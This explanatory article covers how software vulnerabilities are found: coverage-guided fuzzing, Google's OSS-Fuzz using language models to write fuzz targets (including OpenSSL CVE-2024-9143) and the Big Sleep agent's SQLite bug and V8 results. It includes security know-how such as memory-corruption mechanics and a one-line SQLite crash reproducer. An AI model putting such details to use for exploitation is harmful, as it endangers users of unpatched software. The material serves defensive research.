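# What Google's Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz AI results show about AI vulnerability discovery

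## How security flaws in software are found

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Human experts look for them by reading code and by running fuzzers, programs that feed other programs enormous numbers of generated inputs until something fails. Since 2023 Google has also used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first in its fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz and then in a newer project called Big Sleep. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a previously unknown flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts internet traffic, and Big Sleep found one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The significance of these finds depends on what the older methods could already do.

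### Vulnerabilities, crashes and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses that, when exploited, damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (*Vulnerabilities*, 2022). For example, an attacker could read someone's passwords, alter their bank balance or take their web server offline.

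A flaw that becomes public usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2024-9143 (the OpenSSL flaw). According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the number lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is, since minor and catastrophic flaws both get one.

Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. C and C++, the languages used to write OpenSSL, SQLite and most of the big web browsers, do not automatically prevent this. Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw, was a memory-safety bug that made a server answer a malformed request with whatever was nearby in its memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) cites it as a devastating bug that automated testing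 could easily have found.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm, and a crash is usually far from being one. A crash shows that the program reached a state its programmers had not planned for. To do more than crash the program, an attacker typically has to control what it reads or writes, and where, and gain something useful from that before it stops running. It is often unclear at first whether this is possible. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the design notes of a popular fuzzer, notes that the exploitability of many crashes "can be ambiguous".

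Triage means deciding whether a crash or report is a real flaw, how serious it is and what caused it. Some errors are harmless, while others let an attacker take over a computer. In *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, Smith (2023) shows an error from his work on the security of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A script shrinks a block of memory halfway through an operation on it, and the operation then accesses memory out of bounds. Smith labels this access harmless. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a more serious flaw in DjVuLibre, a library for an old scanned-document format. The researcher Kevin Backhouse turned it into a full exploit, in which the attacker takes control of an Ubuntu computer when the victim opens one malicious file.

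A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but remains open on machines whose owners have not yet updated them. A flaw that someone finds and fixes before the software ships becomes neither. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The security firm Mandiant studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023. Attackers first used 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

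### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Purely random inputs do badly, since most programs reject garbage almost immediately and the interesting code lies further in. Modern fuzzers therefore measure code coverage, the share or number of lines of a program that a set of test inputs has run, and use it to steer. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer that made this method popular, works in a loop:

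1. Take an input from a pool. The pool can start with a few valid files, or with a single empty one.
2. Change the input slightly: flip a bit, put in an extreme number, delete or insert a block.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for someone to examine.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.
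6. Go back to the first step, hundreds or thousands of times a second.

The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, inserts a few extra instructions at every branch so the fuzzer can track which code an input reaches. Whenever execution passes from one block of code to another, these instructions add one to a counter for that pair of blocks. AFL keeps an input if it produces a new pair or substantially changes a count. For example, it keeps an input that makes a loop run twice instead of once, but not one that only makes it run 48 times instead of 47.

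*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, uses a toy program to show the benefit of coverage-based fuzzing. The program takes four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". It checks them in order and stops at the first mismatch. Each character is one byte with 256 possible values, so a blind guess has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of causing the crash, or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

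With coverage feedback, the fuzzer can find the four bytes one at a time. On each try, it picks one of the four positions at random and puts a random byte there. The chance of putting a "b" in the first position is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. When that happens, the program runs its second check for the first time, so the fuzzer detects new code and adds the input to the pool. Starting from that input, the fuzzer needs another 1,024 tries on average to get the "a" as well. Finding all four bytes takes about 4,096 tries, roughly a millionth of what blind guessing needs.

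That figure assumes a fuzzer that moves on as soon as it makes progress. AFL in its ordinary form spends a more or less fixed budget on each input it has kept. With a budget of 65,536 tries per input, the crash arrives after about 262,000, which is still nothing to a computer. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, runs a version of the same program, starting from the word "good". After 30,000 inputs the blind fuzzer had got no further than "bo". The guided one had kept "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", and so was one character short of the crash. (It was slower than the arithmetic suggests, probably because it makes several random edits at once and often spoils letters that were already right.)

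The advantage also appears on real software. The AFL design notes report a test on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. The test started from a dummy text file that exercised 163 transitions between blocks of code. Blind fuzzing raised that number to 265, while AFL raised it to 2,597 with a comparable number of runs.

This depends on the program checking one byte at a time, though. If it compares all four bytes with the secret value in a single step, the fuzzer can't detect that three are correct, and the odds go back to 1 in 4.3 billion. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors with fuzzers, describes this as a historical weakness of the approach. In *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), AFL spent 12 hours and about 311 million inputs on a small function and never found the one path that needed an exact 32-bit number along with some narrow conditions on two other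 inputs. Newer fuzzers have ways around this. AFL++, the successor to AFL, can split a large comparison into small ones, so that it can again find the value one byte at a time. It can also copy the value the program is comparing against into the input, provided the program has not transformed the input first.

### Making silent errors visible

The loop above detects crashes, but many memory-safety bugs don't cause one. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer will often get some byte back and keep running. So testers set up the program to crash on such errors.

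One way to catch a bug is with an assertion, a line of code that states something that must be true at that point, such as that a position in a list is not negative. If the statement is false, the program stops at once. Developers usually turn assertions on in the debug builds they use for testing and leave them out of the release builds that go to users. The same bug can therefore stop a debug build cleanly but silently corrupt memory in a release build, as the 2024 SQLite bug did.

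Memory-error detectors do a similar job without requiring the programmer to foresee the problem. AddressSanitizer, the best known, adds checks to the program's reads and writes and halts the program if it accesses memory that is out of bounds or already freed. It prints a report with the type of error, the address and the chain of function calls that led to the error, which makes triage much easier.

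Neither device helps much with a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. To catch such an error, a tester needs an independent way to know the right answer. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia describe researchers who fed the same generated programs to several C compilers and compared the results, finding more than 280 bugs. Few kinds of software have a readily available alternative to compare with, so fuzzing has remained mostly a method for finding crashes.

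### What years of fuzzing leave behind

Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It combines several fuzzers, including AFL++, with memory-error detectors and a large pool of computers. In its first eight years it reported over 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), and by May 2025 the count on the project's home page, *OSS-Fuzz*, had passed 13,000. Despite this success, OSS-Fuzz has missed some flaws in the software it tests.

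Some flaws survived because the fuzzer never ran the code that contained them. A fuzzer cannot run OpenSSL directly, because OpenSSL is a library, a collection of functions for other programs to call. Someone has to write a fuzz target (also called a harness), a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. Code that no fuzz target calls stays untested however long the fuzzer runs. In 2023 Google said that fuzzing covered, on average, only around 30% of an OSS-Fuzz project's code, and that writing fuzz targets was one of the few steps in the process that nobody had yet automated.

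Open-source projects vary widely in how thoroughly they are fuzzed. OpenSSL has 139 fuzz targets. GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux desktops, had two active fuzz targets and about 19% coverage after seven years in OSS-Fuzz. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it. DjVuLibre, the library behind the one-click exploit, was not in the OSS-Fuzz build, although Ubuntu's document viewer included it by default. Coverage also depends on which code people choose to test. With media formats, they tend to test the code that reads files, because files are an obvious way to attack, and neglect the code that writes them.

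More coverage would fix those cases, but not the ones where the fuzzer repeatedly runs the faulty line without trying the value that triggers the bug. GitHub illustrates this with a snippet from a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a padding size chosen by the client. If the client sends a padding of exactly 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. Every other value takes the same path through the code, so the first run already achieves all the possible coverage, and the fuzzer has no way to tell that 4,311 is closer to the fatal value than 7. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding the bug. A tester can add artificial branches so that different ranges of padding count as different paths, but only after suspecting that the padding matters.

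Fuzzers also struggle to find flaws that depend on a combination of conditions. Smith gives the example of an older JavaScript flaw that requires three things: an array, a script that empties the array at an unexpected moment, and a call that copies part of the array while this happens. A fuzzer registers progress when it finds each of these separately. Combining them may run no new code, so the fuzzer gets little feedback to guide it toward the combination.

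### Reading the code instead

A human auditor who reads the web server's division can work out what makes the divisor zero with a minute of algebra. Auditors can also find bugs that take a long time to trigger. Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, had a 32-bit counter that would wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion increments, after which the program could go on using memory it had already released. Backhouse's demonstration took 12 hours to run, which GitHub judged too long for a realistic attack. Fuzzers commonly stop each run after a few milliseconds, so they would never trigger this bug, but a reader who knows how counters behave might notice it. Auditing is expensive, however, because good auditors are scarce and there is a lot of code to read.

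Auditors can save effort through variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to one already found and fixed. The auditor reads the fix, works out what the programmer had misunderstood, and looks for other places with the same misunderstanding. Google Project Zero described the starting theory in 2024 as "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". Project Zero kept seeing attackers exploit close relatives of flaws that vendors had already patched. It concluded that fuzzing was failing to catch these variants and that manual variant analysis was cost-effective for attackers.

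Google formed Project Zero in 2014 as a team of security researchers who study zero-days in widely used software, both Google's own and other companies', to make such flaws harder to find and exploit. Project Zero worked with Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, on Big Sleep.

Google used a language model differently in the two projects. In OSS-Fuzz, the model writes fuzz targets, and a conventional fuzzer still does the searching. In Big Sleep, the model does the auditor's work. It reads the code, identifies where a flaw might be, and tries to confirm it with an input that crashes the program.

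## Fuzz targets written by a language model

In 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team began testing whether a language model could write the fuzz targets that maintainers had no time for. The job also included fixing first drafts, which often fail, and explaining the crashes that working targets produce.

### From an untested function to a crash report

The process starts with Fuzz Introspector, a tool that looks for promising code that existing targets barely test. Work on that code then goes through five steps, which Google modelled on what a human developer would do:

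1. Draft a target. The model receives the function's source code and the code of other functions that call it, and writes a first version from these.
2. Repair compile errors. If the draft doesn't compile, the model receives the compiler's error messages and revises it.
3. Run the target briefly and repair runtime mistakes. A target that crashes at once is probably at fault itself. One draft asked SQLite to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model fixed it by creating the table first.
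4. Run the target at length and triage the crashes. A conventional fuzzer does the running. The model then gets each crash report and has to decide whether the target or the project is to blame.
5. Patch the flaw.

Triage is tricky because a mistake in the target can look just like a flaw in the library. Google gives an example from snappy, a compression library. AddressSanitizer reported that the program had read memory after freeing it, and the chain of function calls ended inside snappy's code. But the target had caused the error by giving snappy the addresses of some data, then freeing the data before snappy read it. The model correctly attributed the crash to the target. If it had attributed the crash to snappy, a maintainer might have searched for a bug that didn't exist.

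In August 2023 only the first two steps worked. Google (2023) reported that the model's early attempts did not compile. After several rounds of changes to the prompts, projects' code coverage rose by between 1.5 and 31 percentage points. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage went from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same. Another target rediscovered a 2022 OpenSSL flaw in code that no fuzz target had covered before.

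Google released the framework, oss-fuzz-gen, as open source in January 2024. In a test on 297 projects, it produced at least one useful target for 160, according to the framework's public description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *google/oss-fuzz-gen*. By November 2024 the model could do the first four steps, though people still reviewed the crashes before Google reported them. Patching was not yet automated. In a separate experiment, Google had used a model to write patches and resolved 15% of the bugs it tried to fix, SecurityWeek reported.

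### The results of November 2024

Google announced that model-written targets had added coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January. These targets ran more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier targets had not, about 1,400 per project. They also led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

The most striking coverage gain was in oneDNN, a library of routines for neural networks, where the number of covered lines rose from 77 to 5,434, an increase of about 7,000%. The project's older fuzz targets had compiled only 210 lines of its code, so most of the gain came from compiling code that the old test build had left out. That is still useful, but it doesn't mean the model reached code where fuzzers had been stuck for years. The framework's description includes a footnote warning about this effect.

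It is unclear which model wrote the targets. SC Media's *Google’s AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities* attributes all 26 finds to code-bison, a Google coding model that was already old by then. The public list of bugs gives the model only as "Vertex AI", Google's cloud platform for running models. The framework's list of supported models uses the Vertex AI name only for two versions of code-bison, so SC Media may well be right, but the bug list doesn't confirm it. If it is right, a fairly weak model was enough to get these results.

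### CVE-2024-9143

The best-known of the 26 is in OpenSSL's code for elliptic curves over binary fields, an uncommon type of the curves used to generate many encryption keys. The definition of such a curve includes a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The function BN_GF2m_poly2arr() converts this polynomial into a list of its exponents. For example, x⁷ + x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + 1 becomes 7, 6, 5, 4, 0, where the 0 represents the constant term.

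Another function, BN_GF2m_mod_arr(), then goes through the list until it reaches the 0. Every valid polynomial has a 0 in its list, but OpenSSL never checked for it. With x⁷ + x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x, the list is 7, 6, 5, 4, 1, and the function carries on past the end. It treats whatever is in memory there as more exponents and uses them to work out where to write, so the bug can cause both out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes.

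Dukhovni (2024) fixed the flaw with a short patch, *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*. It replaced a check that the polynomial was not zero with a check that it had a constant term, limited the polynomial's size, and added tests that include the faulty polynomial above. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024. The patch is dated 19 September, and OpenSSL published it with an advisory on 16 October.

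OpenSSL (2024) rated the bug's severity as Low in that advisory and did not issue a special release. An attacker would need an application that accepts curve parameters from untrusted sources in what OpenSSL called an "exotic" encoding. In all the protocols that OpenSSL knew of, the two sides either choose from a list of named curves or describe the curve in a standard format that cannot express a polynomial without a constant term. Website certificates also use that format, so a malicious certificate could not trigger the bug. OpenSSL could not easily rule out an attacker running their own code on a vulnerable application, but it thought such an application was unlikely to exist.

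The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with its own offshoot of OpenSSL, seem to have valued this code even less. They deleted their whole copy of the file, *bn_gf2m.c*, in April 2023, and gave the reason in its change history as "GF2m bites the dust. It won't be missed."

Google called OpenSSL "critical", SC Media called it "vital", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* noted that most HTTPS websites rely on it. These are fair descriptions of the library, but a reader could easily mistake them for descriptions of the flaw, which could not be reached through any protocol the OpenSSL project knew of.

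Google also said that the flaw had probably been there for two decades, and the source code supports this. The header of OpenSSL's *bn_gf2m.c* has a 2002 copyright notice from Sun Microsystems, which contributed the code. Apple's published copy of OpenSSL 0.9.8, a version from 2005, has the same loop that runs until it reaches a zero.

Its other claim was that the existing human-written targets could not have found the bug. This is plausible, because a target that feeds certificates or other standard formats to OpenSSL can never produce the faulty polynomial. But the claim covers only existing targets, and a person could have written a new one that called the curve functions directly. Dukhovni also mentioned that someone had earlier reported "a closely related issue", so people had come close to the bug by other routes.

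### What the model contributed

Google described the OpenSSL flaw as one of the first in critical software "discovered by LLMs". OpenSSL credited the report to "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen", which is more accurate because the model wrote the fuzz target, but a conventional fuzzer generated the input that made it crash. The model could help sort real crashes from false ones, but people reviewed the results, and Dukhovni wrote the fix.

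The model deserves credit for the find, because without the new target the fuzzer would have kept testing the same code as before. But the model only had to write a program that called the right functions with varied inputs. It didn't have to notice, before the crash, that OpenSSL failed to check for a constant term. The 26 vulnerabilities are therefore good evidence that models can write useful test code, but very little evidence about whether they can spot a flaw by reading.

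### A function that already had a target

One of the 26 bugs was in cJSON, a C library that reads JSON. A person had already written a fuzz target for the function that contained the bug, but fuzzing with that target had not revealed it.

OSV's *CVE-2023-53154* (2025) describes a bug triggered by the seven-character input `{"1":1,`. When a program passes this text and its length to `cJSON_ParseWithLength`, the parser looks for another entry after the comma and reads past the end of the text. C programs normally mark the end of a text with a zero byte. If a fuzz target always included this byte, the parser would stop there, so the target could run every line of the parser without triggering the bug. Coverage would not reveal the omission, because it records which lines ran, not the state of memory when they ran.

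This bug was also minor, with a severity score of 2.9 out of 10. *Fix heap buffer overflow* (orri, 2024) fixed it with five added lines.

There was much more left to find in the library. Rogers, in *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, used a mix of AI, manual fuzzing and review to find 33 security issues that were still in the current code, although people had already reported several of them. Thirteen are memory-safety bugs or ways to make a program crash. Most of the other 20 lose data or change the wrong part of a document without any warning, so a fuzzer that waits for crashes would not notice them. (Some of the 33 only matter if a program uses the library in an odd way, such as replacing an item in a list with the list itself.)

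### Most of the crashes are false

The published vulnerabilities remained after a lot of filtering. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the framework's output before that filtering. The researchers ran oss-fuzz-gen on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The generated targets produced 4,835 crashes, and the system's own triage attributed 70% of them to errors in the targets. These results are unflattering, although the test wasn't independent, since half of the researchers work at Google.

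The rate is high partly because oss-fuzz-gen tests functions deep inside the program, since projects in OSS-Fuzz usually have targets for their public functions already. These internal functions often rely on other code to check their inputs first. For example, a function in LibRaw, which reads photos from digital cameras, expects a complete image object. The target gave it random bytes, and the function crashed. If all the code that calls this function builds the object properly, no real photo could cause that crash.

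Amusuo and colleagues tried two remedies, each using an agent, a model that works in steps using tools. The first remedy's agent looked up how a function should be called before another agent wrote the target, which reduced crashes by only 2–8%. The second remedy's agent checked whether a crash could happen when the program ran normally, and it rejected 57–65% of the crashes that earlier triage had accepted as real. But the researchers read 20 of its analyses and found only ten reliable. When it judged 200 crashes three times each, it reached the same verdict all three times for only 68% of them.

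Some of these disagreements don't have an obvious right answer. One run classified a crash as real because a user could set a certain value to zero, while another classified it as not real on the assumption that no user would. CVE-2024-9143 is a similar case, because the affected function fails on an input that no known protocol would give it. OpenSSL counted it as a vulnerability anyway, because an application could in principle pass such an input through a public function.

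Researchers outside Google have had similar trouble. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) tested a tool called HarnessAgent, which found 15 real bugs but also produced 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the fuzz target called internal functions at the wrong time or with impossible values.

The best results so far come from checking the target before fuzzing starts. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model tries to break its own target with hostile inputs. The researchers submitted 42 bug reports to 23 projects, and developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. On a set of 100 functions or features with good human-written targets, the system matched the coverage of the human targets and beat oss-fuzz-gen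 by about 7 to 8 percentage points. The researchers were testing their own tool, so the developers' verdicts are stronger evidence than the coverage results.

Human-written targets have faults too. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 targets in use at OSS-Fuzz and found 53 problems, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Fixing them exposed two bugs in the libraries themselves. One, a memory-safety bug in OpenSSL's code for the old encryption method DES, had been there for over 25 years.

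Model-written targets are cheap to produce. In tests by Amusuo and colleagues, each attempt cost about $0.94 in model fees, or $43.50 per project, and the resulting targets covered 8.4% of a project's code on average. Maintainers' attention is harder to get. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated targets, 58% never replied. Those who did reply worried mainly about false reports, which earlier automated tools had sent them in large numbers.

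### The framework since 2024

Oss-fuzz-gen now uses several agents, of which one drafts the target, another improves it, and two more analyse coverage and crashes, with access to tools such as a debugger. The framework also supports Java and Python. But its public bug count grew only from 26 in November 2024 to 30 in autumn 2025. Google said in 2024 that its results probably contained more flaws than it had reported, so the slow growth may be due more to the difficulty of triage than to a lack of bugs.

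The fifth step came in July 2026, when *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach suggested patches to its reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, writes the patches, and the system tests whether each one stops the crash without breaking anything else. During the trial phase, Google engineers also review every patch before a maintainer sees it.

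## Big Sleep, an agent that reads code and tests its guesses

In mid-2023, Google Project Zero started the work that led to Big Sleep. It called the project Naptime, joking that its researchers could nap while the tool did their jobs.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced Naptime in June 2024. It gives an agent four tools that imitate a human researcher's:

- A code browser shows the source of a function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
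- A Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds complicated inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input, pauses it at chosen points and shows the values of its variables there.
- A reporter lets the agent declare success or give up.

The agent repeatedly reads code, forms a guess, tests it by running an input in the debugger and revises it based on the result. When the agent declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed. The program is built with AddressSanitizer, so many otherwise silent memory errors also count as crashes. Glazunov and Brand wanted this check because models can produce plausible but vague accounts of vulnerabilities, which are hard to grade. Naptime makes many independent attempts because having a model consider several guesses within one attempt, as they had hoped to do, proved very inefficient.

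They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small C++ programs with planted flaws. Meta had shown each model the source code and asked for a crashing input without giving it room to reason. Under those rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. With Naptime it scored 1.00. Part of the gain came from trying more often, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored 0.20. But a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, so the tools and the room to reason mattered more.

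On a harder set of programs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of these programs had an unintended shortcut, an assertion that stopped the program whenever it read an unexpected character. When they removed the assertion, the score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 without Naptime. The controller had correctly detected crashes, but a crash may have a different cause from the one the tester was looking for.

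The two researchers called the models' work "admittedly rather basic". A benchmark program always contains a bug, and the model knows how input reaches the program. In real software, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control.

The team narrowed that problem by using variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to a known one. By the autumn of 2024, Google DeepMind had joined and Naptime had become Big Sleep. For its first large test on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones. It gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change and asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

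### The SQLite bug

The bug was in the code for `generate_series`, an SQLite feature that acts like a table but calculates its rows, such as the numbers from 1 to 10, instead of storing them. Before running a query, SQLite calls the function `seriesBestIndex`, which goes through the query's conditions and records which ones concern the start, stop and step of the series. It stores the results in `aIdx`, an array of seven numbers.

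SQLite identifies the column in each condition by a number, `iColumn`. Start, stop and step are columns 1, 2 and 3, so the function subtracts 1 to get positions 0, 1 and 2 in the array. But a query can also set a condition on ROWID, the identifier of a row. ROWID isn't an ordinary column, and SQLite marks it with the special value −1. The error then unfolds as follows:

1. The query requires ROWID to equal some number, so `iColumn` is −1.
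2. The function subtracts 1 and gets −2.
3. It writes to `aIdx[-2]`, two places before the array begins.

Each entry takes up four bytes, so the write lands eight bytes too early. In the release build that Google Project Zero tested, those bytes held the lower half of a pointer, which stored the memory address of the condition the function was processing. The write replaced that half, and the program used the damaged pointer on the next pass through the loop. The team judged this "likely exploitable" but published no exploit, and the effect depends on how the compiler arranges memory.

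The agent did not trigger this corruption because it was testing a debug build of SQLite. That build has an assertion that the position must be between 0 and 2, so the program stopped before the bad write. Google's researchers worked out what would happen in a release build.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model. It started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries that contain OR. The agent flagged two functions involved in that planning as possible sources of a bug and tried to test them by modifying the test that came with the change. This failed because the test needed a module that the agent's copy of SQLite did not include. The agent correctly interpreted the error message, searched the source for similar features that were built in, and chose `generate_series`.

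It then tried to write a query that would cause "incorrect constraint handling", without a clear idea of what that might be. The query did crash SQLite, but in `seriesBestIndex`, which was not one of the functions it had suspected. Only after the crash did the agent identify the problem with ROWID and write a one-line reproducer:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

Its explanation was good enough that the team considered it almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. (It listed the stop and step columns in the wrong order, but nothing depended on that.)

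People had chosen the software, filtered the changes, written the prompt and built SQLite with its assertions on. The agent chose what to read and run, recovered from the failed test and diagnosed the crash, which is more than the model in OSS-Fuzz had to do. It had a rough idea of where trouble might be, tried things there and hit a neighbouring bug, rather than predicting the bug from the code and then confirming it. Project Zero observed that human researchers often find bugs through such exploration too.

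For the same reason, the find is weaker evidence for variant analysis than some commentators took it to be. The agent started from a change to query planning that Google did not describe as a security fix, and the bug was only loosely related to that change. Willison wrote in a short comment, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, that models are great at matching patterns and that a description of an old vulnerability helps them find new ones. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* likewise described the agent's starting point as a recently patched vulnerability.

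### Could a fuzzer have found it?

Fuzzers had missed the bug largely because hardly anyone was fuzzing the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz built its SQLite target without `generate_series`. Another fuzz target did include it, but used an older version of the function that did not have the bug. A ready-made setup also existed for fuzzing the program the agent had tested, but few people seem to have used it.

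Google Project Zero therefore tried that setup itself. The team made sure the starting inputs contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid", then ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. Adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary did not help much either. AFL seemed to find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that triggers it, because code coverage gave it little guidance toward that query.

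This shows that the bug was not trivial for AFL, but 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, a tiny fraction of the time OSS-Fuzz has spent on some projects. The team acknowledged that AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, because most of its edits produce invalid queries. A fuzzer made for SQL would do better. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

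### A first, with qualifiers

Google announced the find on 1 November 2024. It believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

Google's claim to a first is probably true, but it is narrow and depends on its qualifiers. In August 2024, Team Atlanta had used its own AI-based system to find an SQLite bug at AIxCC, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Google credited the team and chose SQLite because of that find. The bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use the memory address zero. This usually only crashes the program, so the bug doesn't count as "exploitable". The OpenSSL flaw that OSS-Fuzz had reported a few weeks earlier doesn't count either, because it wasn't found by an "agent".

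The bug posed little practical risk because SQLite's developers fixed it the same day Google reported it, in early October, before it reached an official release. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* called it a zero-day "in the wild", a phrase that normally means attackers are already using a flaw. ITPro also reported that Google thought the bug would be difficult to exploit, but Google had said only that it was hard for a person to see how to trigger it.

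Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, told IT Brew that the demonstration was "impressive" but the bug "relatively simple". He was mainly concerned that the agent needed the full source code, which outsiders don't have for products such as Windows or Adobe Reader. That matters less for companies checking their own software, and Childs expected models to be most useful before release, alongside fuzzing and manual review. Brand, who worked on both Naptime and Big Sleep, agreed that larger programs such as browsers and operating systems were still an open research problem.

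### Twenty more flaws

In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, including the media library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. By then it had also found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, but that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

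The batch of 20 flaws showed that the 2024 find was not a fluke, but the agent's reliability remained unclear because Google did not say how many reports the experts had rejected, and it withheld details of the flaws until developers could fix them. Vlad Ionescu, co-founder of RunSybil, a startup that makes AI tools for finding bugs, told TechCrunch that Big Sleep was a "legit" project. He cited its design, Project Zero's experience and DeepMind's computing resources, so he was judging the team more than the 20 flaws.

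The human check made sense because many maintainers were then receiving worthless AI-generated reports. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas of ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, recalls that most of what a project received from language models in 2025 was likely to be "slop". By mid-2026, Aas thought such a report probably described a real bug, even if it was often wrong about how serious or exploitable the bug was.

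### Big Sleep against a specialised fuzzer

Since April 2026, Big Sleep has run automatically on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Once a day it reviews the newest code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. V8 already had Fuzzilli, a Google fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs to break such engines. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up new code within a few hours. The Big Sleep team's 2024 caveat was about target-specific fuzzers like Fuzzilli, so V8 is a good place to test it.

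Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared the two tools' reports from April to September 2026. Which tool comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports typed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerability reports that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

The first count overstates Big Sleep's security impact because many of its early reports concerned configuration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. These were legitimate bugs, but they had little effect on real-world security.

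The second count overstates Fuzzilli's results, because one flaw can crash V8 in slightly different ways and so produce several reports. For example, the system that files the reports opened a Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it later the same day, without any developer acting on it. The crash had stopped happening, most likely because someone had fixed the same flaw under another report.

Groß prefers to count only reports that at least one fix refers to, excluding duplicates and behaviour the developers intended. By that standard, 47% of Big Sleep's vulnerability reports were useful, against 21% of Fuzzilli's. The gap between the totals, 45 and 37, could easily be chance, and Groß called it roughly a tie. So the 2024 caveat was no longer clearly true by 2026, at least for V8, where a general-purpose model with a few tools had caught up with a fuzzer that specialists had built for this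 one kind of program.

In the bug tracker, the overlap between the bugs the two tools found was 25%. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, perhaps because a bug that one tool finds may be gone before the other gets to it. Groß therefore also ran experiments to see which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could in principle find, and put that overlap at roughly 60%. On either figure, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the tools. Groß recommends that software makers use both.

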